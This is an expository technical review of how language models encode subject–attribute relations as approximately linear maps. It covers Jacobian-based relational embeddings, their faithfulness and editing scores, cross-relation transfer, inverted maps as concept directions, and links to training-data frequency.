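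This success shows that matrices can express relations, but training forced the vectors into a form that suits matrices. Language models learn only to predict text, and Hernandez and colleagues ask whether they still contain linear maps from subject to answer.

### From the model to a matrix

Let s be the subject representation at some layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model computes o from s through all its remaining layers, and we can write this whole computation as one function,

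o = F(s, c)

where c is the rest of the prompt. F is highly non-linear, but any smooth function looks straight from close enough. Near a particular subject representation s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W (s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, which is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes. In GPT-J both vectors have 4,096 numbers, so W has nearly 17 million entries. Multiplying out the bracket gives an affine map:

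F(s, c) ≈ W s + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − W s₀

Calculus guarantees this only near s₀. The empirical claim is that the same W and b also work for other subjects of the relation, which may be far from s₀.

A map based on one subject would inherit that subject's quirks, so Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at each of eight example subjects and take averages:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of [ F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ ]

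Each prompt begins with the other seven examples and their answers. Without them, the model might follow "Miles Davis plays the" with a plausible word other than an instrument. Averaging gives the right map if F is a linear function plus an error whose value and slope both average to zero across subjects. Eight examples were the most that fitted on one of the graphics cards used, but performance mostly levelled off after five.

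This procedure has an advantage over a trained probe because it isn't fitted to labels. It uses derivatives, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in s. In the four-name example near the start, the "she" score has a derivative of 1 with respect to the second number and 0 with respect to the first. A map built from derivatives would therefore give no weight to the first number, however well that number separates women's names from men's.

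### Why the slope is too small

When Hernandez and colleagues applied the averaged map to new subjects, it moved the output in roughly the right direction but not far enough. They measured the shortfall by adding up the true derivatives along straight lines between pairs of subjects. The actual change in the output was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

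They blame layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states to a standard size, so that a change in the size of the input doesn't carry through to the output. Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant, β:

LRE(s) = β W s + b

A toy model illustrates the problem. Suppose s and o are single numbers and the model computes F(s) = s / (1 + |s|), answering "trumpet" when the result is positive and "guitar" when it is negative. The curve is steep near zero and flattens on both sides.

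The examples are three trumpeters at s = 1 and one guitarist at s = −1. F is 0.5 for each trumpeter and −0.5 for the guitarist, and its slope is 0.25 at all four, so W = 0.25. Subtracting W times s from F leaves 0.25 for each trumpeter and −0.25 for the guitarist, and the average over the four examples is b = 0.125. But F rises by 1 over the distance of 2 between the guitarist and the trumpeters, so its average slope there is 0.5, twice W.

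Now take a new guitarist at s = −0.4.

| Method | Formula | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | s / (1 + \|s\|) | −0.29 | guitar |
| Map with β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | trumpet |
| Map with β = 1 | 0.25s + 0.125 | 0.025 | trumpet |
| Map with β = 2 | 0.5s + 0.125 | −0.075 | guitar |

The constant pushes the answer towards "trumpet" because most of the examples were trumpeters. With β = 1, the slope is too weak to overcome this. Rohweder and colleagues describe the same problem in real models. Without the boost, the part of the map common to all subjects dominates, and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer.

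They also put β inside the constant, so the map becomes the average of F(sᵢ) + β Jᵢ (s − sᵢ), and β amplifies only the difference between the new subject and the examples. For the toy model with β = 2, the map is 0.5s with no constant. Its output for the new guitarist is −0.2, which is closer to the model's −0.29.

In GPT-J, boosting β from 1 to 2.25, the value Hernandez and colleagues settled on, raised average faithfulness across relations from 43% to 59%. Faithfulness then declined slowly, to 52% at β = 5. With β = 0, every subject of a relation gets the same answer, and faithfulness was 17%. This is a rough floor, though the majority baseline for each relation might be higher.

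Researchers have to tune one number, β, by looking at results, which weakens the claim that the map comes directly from the model. Valer and colleagues found that the outcome is very sensitive to such choices, and they call the Jacobian approximation "crude".

### The facts and the scoring rules

The dataset has four categories of relation.

| Category | Relations | Examples | Examples GPT-J answers correctly | Typical relation |
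|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country to capital |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit to colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | verb to past tense |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | name to religion |

The factual relations come from Wikidata and from CounterFact, a collection of facts for research on model editing. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the rest. The relations vary widely in size, from 994 people and their mothers to 19 presidents and their years of birth.

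They test a map only on facts that the model gets right, which is about half of them. Their definition of faithfulness counts how often the map's answer matches the model's, and on these facts it agrees with the definition in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, which counts how often the map's answer is correct.

The filter also limits the scores to subjects about which GPT-J answers correctly. A map could plausibly do worse on obscure people and places.

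For each relation, the researchers searched for the best layer at which to read s. In GPT-J, this ranged from the starting vectors, before any processing, to layer 11 of 28. They used the same β for all relations in a model and repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples.

Scoring uses only the first token of the answer. This is usually harmless, because on average 93% of a relation's answers have a unique first token. But the 968 fathers in the dataset have only 400 different first tokens, and the 69 universities have only 37, because many begin with "University". A map that outputs "University" for everyone would be scored as correct for many people.

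Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case with OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. Its tokenizer splits a year such as 1743 into a space followed by digits. The model and the map both produced the space, so faithfulness was 100% for presidents' years of birth and election. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years.

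### How faithful the maps are

Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with reported scores. The table gives a selection, along with the causality scores discussed below and Rohweder and colleagues' results for OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Distinct answers | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% | – |
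| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% | – |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |

The grammatical relations are the most impressive. A map that gets 95% of past tenses right can't be returning a common default, because almost every verb has a different past tense. Capitals are nearly as convincing for the same reason. The score for athletes is harder to judge because there are only five possible sports. The paper's running example, which links musicians such as Miles Davis to their instruments, reached just 59% with six possible instruments.

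Faithfulness can also vary between similar relations. GPT-J correctly gives the capitals and currencies of many countries, but the linear map for capitals is far more faithful than the one for currencies.

Hernandez and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones, all of which did worse in every category:

- The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to s, as Geva and colleagues did.
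- Translation adds a constant vector to s, as in the word arithmetic of "king" and "queen", with the constant estimated from the average difference between o and s.
- Linear regression fits an affine map from s to o using the same eight examples.
- The last alternative computes a Jacobian map from the subject's starting vector, before any enrichment.

If the single-direction view were right, adding a fixed vector to the subject representation would be enough to reach the answer. This method, called translation, does poorly, which suggests that a relation has to select and rotate parts of the representation. Using the subject's starting vectors also fails, which is further evidence that enrichment matters.

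The regression comparison is less informative than it looks, because regression can't determine a matrix with millions of entries from eight examples, while each of the eight Jacobians supplies millions of derivatives. The result therefore shows that the Jacobian method makes good use of a few examples, but not that it finds the best linear map. Valer and colleagues trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences and found linear structure that the Jacobian maps did not capture. Their method was also much faster, taking around 40 minutes per relation for all the layers of a model, compared with 30 minutes for a single layer with the Jacobian method.

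The constant b may not always be necessary. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) multiplied s by the average Jacobian without adding b. On morphological relations, which concern the forms of words, this achieved 90% faithfulness, nearly as good as the full map. They used GPT-J and Llama-7b and did not test whether edits based on their maps work.

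### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

The original study used three models that are now of historical interest: GPT-2-XL (2019), GPT-J (2021) and LLaMA-13B (2023). The same relations tended to be easy in all three. The scores per relation in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with those in GPT-2-XL and at 0.71 with those in LLaMA-13B.

OLMo-3-7B seems to show the same broad pattern as GPT-J, since the map is still faithful for capitals but not for fathers. Several relations in between, including landmarks and instruments, did much better than in GPT-J. Some of this improvement may come from the method, because Rohweder and colleagues chose β and the layer separately for each relation, using the same subjects on which they then reported faithfulness. They also kept subjects for which the model's answer was wrong, so the results in the two columns don't come from quite the same test.

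*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) fitted the affine maps to data instead of computing derivatives, using Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with a separate measure of how well the maps fit the models' internal vectors, which means that it reflects more than chance matches between top tokens. The paper warns that absolute scores can be too high when the model and the map both keep producing the same default answer for a relation.

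### Editing the subject with an inverse map

If a map from s to o describes what the model does, running it backwards should show how to change s to get a different answer. Suppose we want GPT-J to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose another subject, such as Cat Stevens, for whom the model answers "guitar".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the final states, o for Davis and o′ for Stevens.
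3. Compute the change to the subject representation that should produce the difference between them, Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o).
4. Replace s with s + Δs at the chosen layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether "guitar" is now the top answer.

The ordinary inverse W⁻¹ works badly here. Any matrix stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions, by factors called singular values. The inverse undoes this, so a direction that W shrinks to a thousandth of its length gets multiplied by 1,000. Most of the small singular values are noise, and the inverse amplifies that noise until it outweighs the useful part of the edit.

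The researchers therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, which keeps only the directions with the largest singular values. They chose the number of directions separately for each relation, keeping between 17 and 243 of the 4,096. Adding directions improved the edits up to a point and then made them worse, while faithfulness stayed about the same.

The causality score is the share of edits that make the intended answer the model's top prediction. It averaged 81% across relations, above the average faithfulness of 59%. The model's text stayed fluent after an edit. When the researchers edited the subject of "Siri was created by" to produce "Google", GPT-J then described Siri's success within Google Maps.

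They compared these edits with an oracle that replaces Miles Davis's whole representation with Cat Stevens's. For the relations they plotted, the edits' success closely followed the oracle's across layers. They also tried inserting the final state o′, or the unembedding vector for "guitar", at the subject's position. This gave different results, so the edit does more than write the answer directly into the subject.

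The high causality scores are less surprising because an edit can succeed without being the right size. With β in the map, the edit should be Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹ (o′ − o), but the researchers left out the division by β because larger edits worked better. In the toy model, turning a trumpeter at s = 1 into a guitarist requires a change of −1 in the output. Dividing by W = 0.25 gives an edit of −4, which moves the trumpeter to −3, far beyond the real guitarist at −1, but the answer still flips. A successful edit therefore shows that the map has found a direction that controls the answer, but it is little evidence that the map has the right scale.

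Causality and faithfulness were strongly correlated across relations, at 0.84 in GPT-J and nearly the same in the other two models. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that faithful maps describe a computation the model really performs. But they chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality. When they chose them for the best faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

They also chose β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58, so the 0.84 is partly a result of tuning. Some of the correlation may also come from the number of possible answers, since relations with hundreds of answers, such as fathers, are hard both to decode and to edit.

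Chanin et al. (2024) invert relational maps, so that they run from answer back to subject, to find a direction for each concept. They report that these directions classify concepts better than standard probes do. For a relation such as name to gender, this would give one vector for each possible answer, as in the single-direction view.

### The rise and fall across layers

A map's faithfulness depends heavily on the chosen layer. For athletes and their sports, a map works well on GPT-J's hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness drops sharply. It rises and falls in a similar way for many other relations.

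The rise occurs because the model needs several layers to build up information about the subject. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects a "mode switch". In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the model also uses the hidden state at "Messi" to predict the next word, "plays". They propose that late layers erase facts about Messi to make room for that prediction.

To test this, they removed the relation's words, so that the examples read "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", followed by "Lionel Messi". This made the sport the next word after the name. As they expected, faithfulness kept improving up to the late layers.

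A simpler explanation fits both results. A Jacobian measures only the influence that s still has on the output. In the full prompt, attention has to carry the sport from "Messi" to the final position, and Geva and colleagues found that this happens in the middle and upper layers. After that, changing the hidden state at "Messi" no longer affects the answer, so the derivatives shrink towards zero and the map fails, even if the sport can still be read from that position.

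In the shortened prompt, "Messi" is the final position, so its hidden state affects the answer through the last layer. The fall in faithfulness is therefore good evidence about when the model has finished reading the subject, but weak evidence that the model erases anything. A probe trained on late hidden states could help decide between the two explanations.

Edits stop working at an earlier layer than the maps do. Hernandez and colleagues explain that each edit changes the subject at a single layer and position. By that layer, other positions may already have picked up information about the original subject, which can still affect the answer.

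### The attribute lens

Once a researcher has a map for a relation, they can apply it to any hidden state in any text. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It decodes a hidden state into an answer for the chosen relation, rather than into a prediction of the next word as the logit lens does.

When the prompt is "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives "basketball" at the name and the lens for universities gives "Princeton", even though the prompt contains no question about sport or education. Both answers are correct for Bradley, a basketball player who became a senator.

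The researchers then tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J produce falsehoods. Some contained a false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo," followed by the start of the same sentence. Others contained the false sentence once and an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all based on facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject.

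| Prompt | Method | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | GPT-J's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | GPT-J's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The lens recovers facts that the model doesn't output. We'd expect roughly this if enrichment depends mostly on the subject's name and the false sentence mainly affects later processing, at the end of the prompt. However, the correct answer was still among GPT-J's top three output tokens for 41% of the repeated falsehoods.

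The MIT News article *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* reports that a model has often stored the correct information even when it answers incorrectly, and that researchers might use the technique to find and correct falsehoods. The experiment supports this only for falsehoods planted in the prompt, and it used only questions that GPT-J could already answer. When a model answers a plain question incorrectly, it may never have learned the right answer, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

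### A mechanism for some relations

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that language models use a simple, interpretable linear scheme for some relations and something more complicated for others. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, for example, no linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness.

The functions retrieved the correct information more than 60% of the time for just under half of the relations, and the average over all relations in GPT-J was 59%. The same article makes this result sound more general than it is by reporting the 60% figure for the functions as a whole.

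Hernandez and colleagues estimated each relation's map separately, so their results can't show whether the model has dozens of independent maps or a few shared ones that overlap. Paccanaro and Hinton had already noticed that a separate matrix for every relation takes a lot of parameters, and suggested building the matrices from a smaller common set.

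## The view that the maps extract shared properties such as gender

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the maps for different relations are interchangeable by applying the map for one relation to the subjects of another. They found that in some cases the map still produced the right answers. They conclude that the map from occupations to gender extracts a coarse property, gender, and also works on other kinds of subject.

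### Swapping maps between relations

Their test, called cross-evaluation, uses a table with one row and one column for every relation. For each cell, they apply the row's map to all the subjects of the column's relation and record the share of correct answers. The diagonal holds each map's score on its own relation. Only the diagonal would have high scores if every map were specific to its relation, whereas the rows and columns of maps that extract the same property form a block of high scores.

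Among the 47 relations of the original dataset, most of GPT-J's maps did best on their own relation, but several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Hernandez and colleagues had picked relations that mostly have little to do with each other, so Christ and colleagues deliberately added overlapping ones, bringing the total to 79. In this larger set, there were groups of relations whose maps scored highly on one another. Such groups also appeared when they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

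| Expected common feature | Examples of relations | Do the maps transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | characteristic, university degree or occupation to gender | Yes, at about 0.65 in every combination |
| Country | landmark to country, language to country | Yes |
| Antonym | adjective to its opposite, noun to its opposite | Yes |
| Colour | fruit to inside colour, fruit to outside colour | Yes, but both maps score only about 0.3 |
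| Answer contained in the subject | theorem to mathematician, chip to manufacturer | Yes |
| Age | animal to its young, occupation to typical age | No |

In the gender block, the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. One explanation is that both maps extract gender and the occupations happened to give a cleaner estimate of it. If each map were specific to its relation, the characteristics map would probably have done better on characteristics.

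Some of the overlap comes only from spelling. A map that copies part of the subject's name can produce "Fermat" from "Fermat's Last Theorem" without encoding any mathematical knowledge. The map for a word's first letter also works well on superlatives. The scoring counts only the first token of an answer, and many superlatives, such as "brightest", start with the same token as the plain adjective.

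Antonyms are harder to describe as a shared property. Being in France is a property of the Eiffel Tower, but "cold" isn't a property of "hot" in the same sense, and the map has to produce a different answer for nearly every word. Antonym maps that work on both nouns and adjectives fit the view that maps encode relations at least as well as the view that they extract properties.

### What a score of 0.65 could mean

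All three relations in the gender block have the same two answers. If 65% of the listed answers in each relation are "man", three maps that always output "man" would produce the whole block without extracting anything. Such a map could also score higher than another relation's own map, if that map responds to its subjects but makes more mistakes. The cross-evaluation tables contain raw scores without a majority baseline, although Christ and colleagues report that baseline in other experiments.

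This is a realistic possibility because the Jacobian formula in their appendix doesn't include the boost β. If the maps in the gender block were computed with that formula, they would tend to give the near-constant answers that Rohweder and colleagues describe.

The country block is stronger evidence. One of its relations links 27 cities to 21 countries, so a map that always outputs the same country can be right for at most seven cities.

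Christ and colleagues also tested five relations that give the gender of named people: authors, scientists, actors, athletes and fictional characters. The answers were again "woman" and "man". The gender relations formed two blocks, one for the named people and one for characteristics, degrees and occupations, rather than the single block the researchers expected. Maps that share the same pair of answers are therefore not always interchangeable. However, the split doesn't quite rule out that each map always gives the same answer, because one group might default to "man" and the other to "woman".

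The split is also hard to explain under the property view, since a map that extracts gender from any kind of subject should work on both names and occupations. An and colleagues found that mentioning a stereotyped occupation shifts a name along a gender axis, which suggests that names and occupations share a direction.

Both findings can be true if names and occupations vary along the same direction but need different cut-offs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that occupations lie between −1 and 1 on a gender axis, with female-leaning ones above 0, while first names lie between 3 and 7, with women's names above 5. A map for occupations would then output "woman" for every name, because every name lies above 0.

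Some algebra makes this precise. When a map only has to choose between "woman" and "man", its choice depends on the difference between their two scores:

(u_woman − u_man) · (Ws + b) = a · s + c

where a = Wᵀ(u_woman − u_man) and c = (u_woman − u_man) · b. All 17 million entries of W reduce to a single direction, a, and a single cut-off, which c determines. Two maps extract the same property if their values of a · s rise and fall together across subjects, even if different cut-offs stop one map from working in place of the other. If c is so large that a · s never changes the sign, the map always gives the same answer.

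This suggests several controls for the gender block:

- Set W to zero, keep b, and repeat the cross-evaluation. If the scores stay near 0.65, the subjects contribute nothing.
- Average the accuracy on "woman" subjects with the accuracy on "man" subjects.
- Compute a · s for the same list of subjects with two different maps and correlate the results. This tests for a common direction whatever the cut-offs are.

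Valer and colleagues' index of collapse is another check. It equals 1 − H(average output) + average H(output), where H is the entropy of a probability distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a map gives "man" a probability of 90% for every subject, the two entropies cancel and the index is 1. If it gives "man" a probability of 100% for half the subjects and "woman" a probability of 100% for the rest, the average output is an even split with entropy 1, each output has entropy 0, and the index is 0. Valer and colleagues applied the index to models' outputs, but it would work equally well on a map's outputs.

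The maps for the age group didn't transfer at all. Its relations share a theme but have different kinds of answers, such as "lamb" for a sheep and "young" for an intern, whereas the country relations draw on the same list of answers. Except in the case of antonyms, what Christ and colleagues call a property may partly be a shared list of answers.

### True answers and the model's answers

Christ and colleagues score a map against the answers in the dataset, while Hernandez and colleagues score it against the model's own answers. The two scores can differ where the model is wrong, so a low cross-evaluation score can mean either that the map is poor or that the model itself answers incorrectly.

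With eight examples per relation, Jacobian maps averaged 0.41 in Christ and colleagues' test, compared with 59% in Hernandez and colleagues' test. The scoring rule may explain some of this gap, but the lack of a boost probably explains more, since Hernandez and colleagues' maps averaged only 43% without one (β = 1).

Scoring against the dataset is a bigger problem for gender, because "What gender is a nurse?" has no true answer. The dataset lists a stereotype, and a map is scored as correct when it gives that answer, even if the model gives a different one. In the tests by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J gave the listed answer for an average of 9.6 of 11 occupations and 15.9 of 22 characteristics. A perfect copy of GPT-J would therefore score about 0.87 on occupations and 0.72 on characteristics. A score of 0.65 is fairly close to that limit for characteristics but well below it for occupations.

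### Forty-seven maps in one small network

If many maps overlap, it should be possible to store them together in much less space, as Paccanaro and Hinton suggested. Christ and colleagues try this with a tensor network, which is a group of number tables that multiply together. In its simplest form, it computes

o = B (r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + r_mT_m) A s

Matrix A compresses the subject representation from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100. Each T is a small table that turns those 100 numbers into 100 others, and B expands the result back to 4,096. All relations use the same A, B and T tables and differ only in the weights r₁ to r_m, which the network computes from a vector that represents the relation.

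47 full matrices have 47 × 4,096², or about 788 million, parameters. With 100 numbers each for the subject and the answer and eight weights for the relation, the network has 4,096 × 208 + 100 × 8 × 100, or about 932,000. Christ and colleagues found that networks with fewer than a million parameters scored well above the full Jacobian maps, which scored 0.41.

That comparison is uneven because Christ and colleagues trained the networks on the dataset's answers, while each Jacobian map had only eight examples. More data helps linear maps in general. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports linear encoding in a case where Hernandez and colleagues had found none, and attributes this partly to more examples per relation. Training on the dataset's answers also makes the networks more like probes, which can pick up information that the model doesn't use. For a fairer comparison,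 Christ and colleagues trained compressed matrices in the same way, but separately for each relation. The networks outperformed those too, so pooling the relations helps.

The gains were smaller on subjects that weren't in the networks' training data. Across the 79 relations, the average score was 0.42, against 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. The networks beat that baseline on 49 relations, tied on eight and did worse on 22.

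Compression is also weaker evidence for shared properties than it first seems, because the original 47 relations compress very well even though their maps mostly fail when swapped. Christ and colleagues infer that the maps have some common structure beyond overlap in meaning. For example, all the maps might read from the same few hundred directions in s and write to the same few hundred in o, without any two of them extracting the same attribute.

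### Relations left out of training

A network that had learned how relations are organised should produce a map for a relation it never trained on, given only the vector that represents the relation. Christ and colleagues tested this by holding out 20 of the 79 relations. The network beat the majority baseline on 15 of them, but did well only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. It seems to have retrieved a map it had already learned for the right property. Adding non-linear layers to process the relation vector made no substantial difference.

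The results for arithmetic were much better. The researchers trained on three quarters of 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and tested on the rest. The average score on the unseen relations was 0.96 over three runs, close to the 0.992 on the training relations. Repeating a default answer could not produce this score, because adding 6 gives a different result for each of the 195 numbers they tested.

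This is probably because these relations lie on a scale. "Plus 7" falls between "plus 6" and "plus 8", so the network can interpolate between maps it has already learned, whereas no relation lies halfway between a country's currency and a band's lead singer. When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples, but it did much worse on new ones.

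The arithmetic result also limits the view that the maps extract shared properties. The maps for "plus 6" and "plus 7" must give different answers for every number, so they can't both be extracting the same coarse property. A linear map can be specific to its relation, so the claim about shared properties is best limited to the everyday relations in the dataset.

### From a map to one direction per answer

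Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, connect these maps to the older idea that an attribute is a direction. They estimate a map from subject to answer and then run it backwards. For the answer "France" in the relation from city to country, they take o, the model's hidden state at that answer, and compute

v_France = W†(o − b)

where W† is the low-rank pseudoinverse that Hernandez and colleagues use for edits. They average the result over the training examples for France and rescale it to length 1. The result is a direction in the space of subject representations that stands for being in France.

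The classifier assigns a new city to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's representation. The edit meant to make the model place Paris in Germany subtracts the France direction from the hidden state at "Paris" and adds the Germany direction, at every layer.

The inverted map has practical advantages over the original. It doesn't have to produce the model's next token, so Chanin and colleagues can take o from an earlier layer. They can also average o over all the tokens of a long answer, which avoids confusing answers that start with the same token.

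They compared these directions with the standard alternatives of a support vector machine (SVM), which is a linear classifier, and the average of the representations of all the training subjects with a given answer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: classification | Llama-2-7B: edits | GPT-J: classification | GPT-J: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
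| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Averaged subjects | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverted map beat the SVM at edits by a statistically significant margin in both models, on all five random splits of the data. For classification, this was true only in Llama-2. In GPT-J, when Chanin and colleagues pooled all the subjects, the SVM did slightly better on two of the five splits. The table averages over relations, so small relations count as much as large ones, and an SVM is likely to struggle most when it has few examples.

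These edit scores aren't comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word ranks first. They also exclude relations such as country to capital, where each answer has only one subject, because a direction for "Oslo" requires a training example with that answer. A map from subject to answer can produce answers that weren't among its examples.

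When the researchers estimated the map from a single example, the France direction worked much better if that example was a city in another country. Over the whole dataset, classification accuracy was 69% when the example had a different answer and 31% when it had the same answer. This puzzled the researchers, who suspect that a different answer has a regularising effect, making the direction less likely to fit the quirks of one example.

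The formula suggests a more specific reason. With one example s₀, the constant is b = o₀ − Ws₀. If o₀ is also the answer we want a direction for, then o − b = Ws₀, and the direction is W†Ws₀. This is the example's representation, restricted to the directions that the pseudoinverse keeps, so it doesn't separate being in France from everything else about that city. If the example has a different answer, the direction also includes the term W†(o − o₀), which represents the contrast between the two answers.

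For gender, the method gives one direction for "woman" and one for "man". Before rescaling, their difference is

v_woman − v_man = W†(o_woman − o_man)

where each o is now an average over examples. The constant b has dropped out, and what remains is a single gender direction at a middle layer. Unlike the axis that An and colleagues took from word pairs, it depends on how the model's later layers turn a subject into an answer.

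This direction generally differs from a, the direction that determines which of the two answers the map chooses. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the most weight to the directions that W stretches most, while the pseudoinverse gives them the least weight of those it keeps. Park and colleagues found a similar difference at the final layer, where one vector measures gender and another changes it. Chanin and colleagues use the same vectors to classify and to edit, but edits worked best at early layers, while classification in Llama-2 kept improving up to layer 19 of 32.

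## The view that decodability depends on what the subject evokes

If maps extract properties, it still isn't clear why they extract some well and others badly. In OLMo-3-7B, affine maps are far more faithful for countries' capitals than for their currencies, and they almost always fail for companies' chief executives. The last of the four views attributes these differences to the subject representation rather than to some relations being more linear than others. On this view, a map works when the hidden state at "France" already favours "Paris" before the prompt has named any relation.

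### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo and colleagues looked for the origin of these associations in models' training text. They took 24 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and counted how often each subject appears together with its object. Earlier research had found that such counts track mentions of the fact quite accurately, even though a passage containing both "France" and "Paris" needn't say that Paris is the capital. They left out social associations such as occupation and gender, because the link between pilots and men doesn't depend on the word "man" the way the link between France and its capital depends on "Paris".

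Most of the work used two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, because their developers publish the training text in the order used for training. The text is divided into sequences of fixed length, and the researchers counted one co-occurrence whenever both terms appeared in the same sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day. For GPT-J, they had to use a search tool that counts whole documents instead of sequences.

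OLMo's developers also release copies of the models saved during training. This let Merullo and colleagues fit maps at eight stages, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They judged the maps mainly by the causality score, which measures how often edits work, because a half-trained model often predicts the same token for every input, which inflates faithfulness.

The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object co-occurred, at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and at 0.59 with that of the object. Nearly all the maps were good above a certain number of co-occurrences. The average causality score passed 90% at about 1,100 co-occurrences per pair in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,400 in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training, so a common relation can have a good map very early in training. The threshold was highest for the smallest model,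 but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Frequency also makes a model more accurate, so the result might only mean that maps work for facts the model knows well. The two explanations are hard to separate because, in OLMo-7B, co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, and in the finished model accuracy and causality were within 11% of each other on average. The best evidence that a model can know facts well without a map working for them comes from stars and their constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%, and these pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. Only one other relation, from products to companies, had a similarly large gap. A cleaner test would be to train models on text in which the co-occurrence counts had been altered.

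Since frequent pairs have better maps, researchers might be able to use map quality to estimate how often words occur in a company's secret training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate these counts. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer, and another added the faithfulness and causality scores. They fitted each version on one language model, tested it on another, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

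For objects in GPT-J's training data, the version with the map scores was right 65% of the time, compared with 42% without them and 31% for always guessing the average. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 41% for both alternatives. Estimates of how often a pair co-occurs were more accurate than always guessing the average in GPT-J (76% against 57%) but only about as accurate in OLMo (68% against 67%).

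Individual estimates vary a lot in accuracy. The forest estimated 57,867 occurrences of "Brown University", the answer to where Emma Watson studied, and the true count was 80,660. It estimated 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which had a true count of 2,817. For Princess Diana, with a true count of 27,094, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry.

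### The entity lens

Training counts lie outside the model. Rohweder and colleagues looked inside it for what they call salience, which is how readily a subject's representation evokes the answer. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had developed to find the words that a hidden state disposes a model to say. The lens is a single matrix for each layer,

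J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the hidden state at some position and h_final is the final state at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 ordinary prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the unembedding then gives a ranked list of tokens. The averaging matters because one prompt may put a hidden state to an unusual use, whereas the average picks out words that the state makes more likely in general.

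The entity lens takes its derivatives from one neutral prompt, "[s] is known for", which names no relation. Its reference subjects s₁, s₂ and so on are entities of the same type as s, so other countries if s is a country. Rohweder and colleagues start from their version of the affine map:

average of [ F(sᵢ) + β Jᵢ (s − sᵢ) ]

The first term is the same for every s, so they drop it. That makes β irrelevant too, because multiplying the whole output by a constant doesn't change the order of the tokens. What remains is the contrastive entity lens:

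CEL(s) = average of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)

The non-contrastive form leaves out the subtraction:

NEL(s) = average of Jᵢ s

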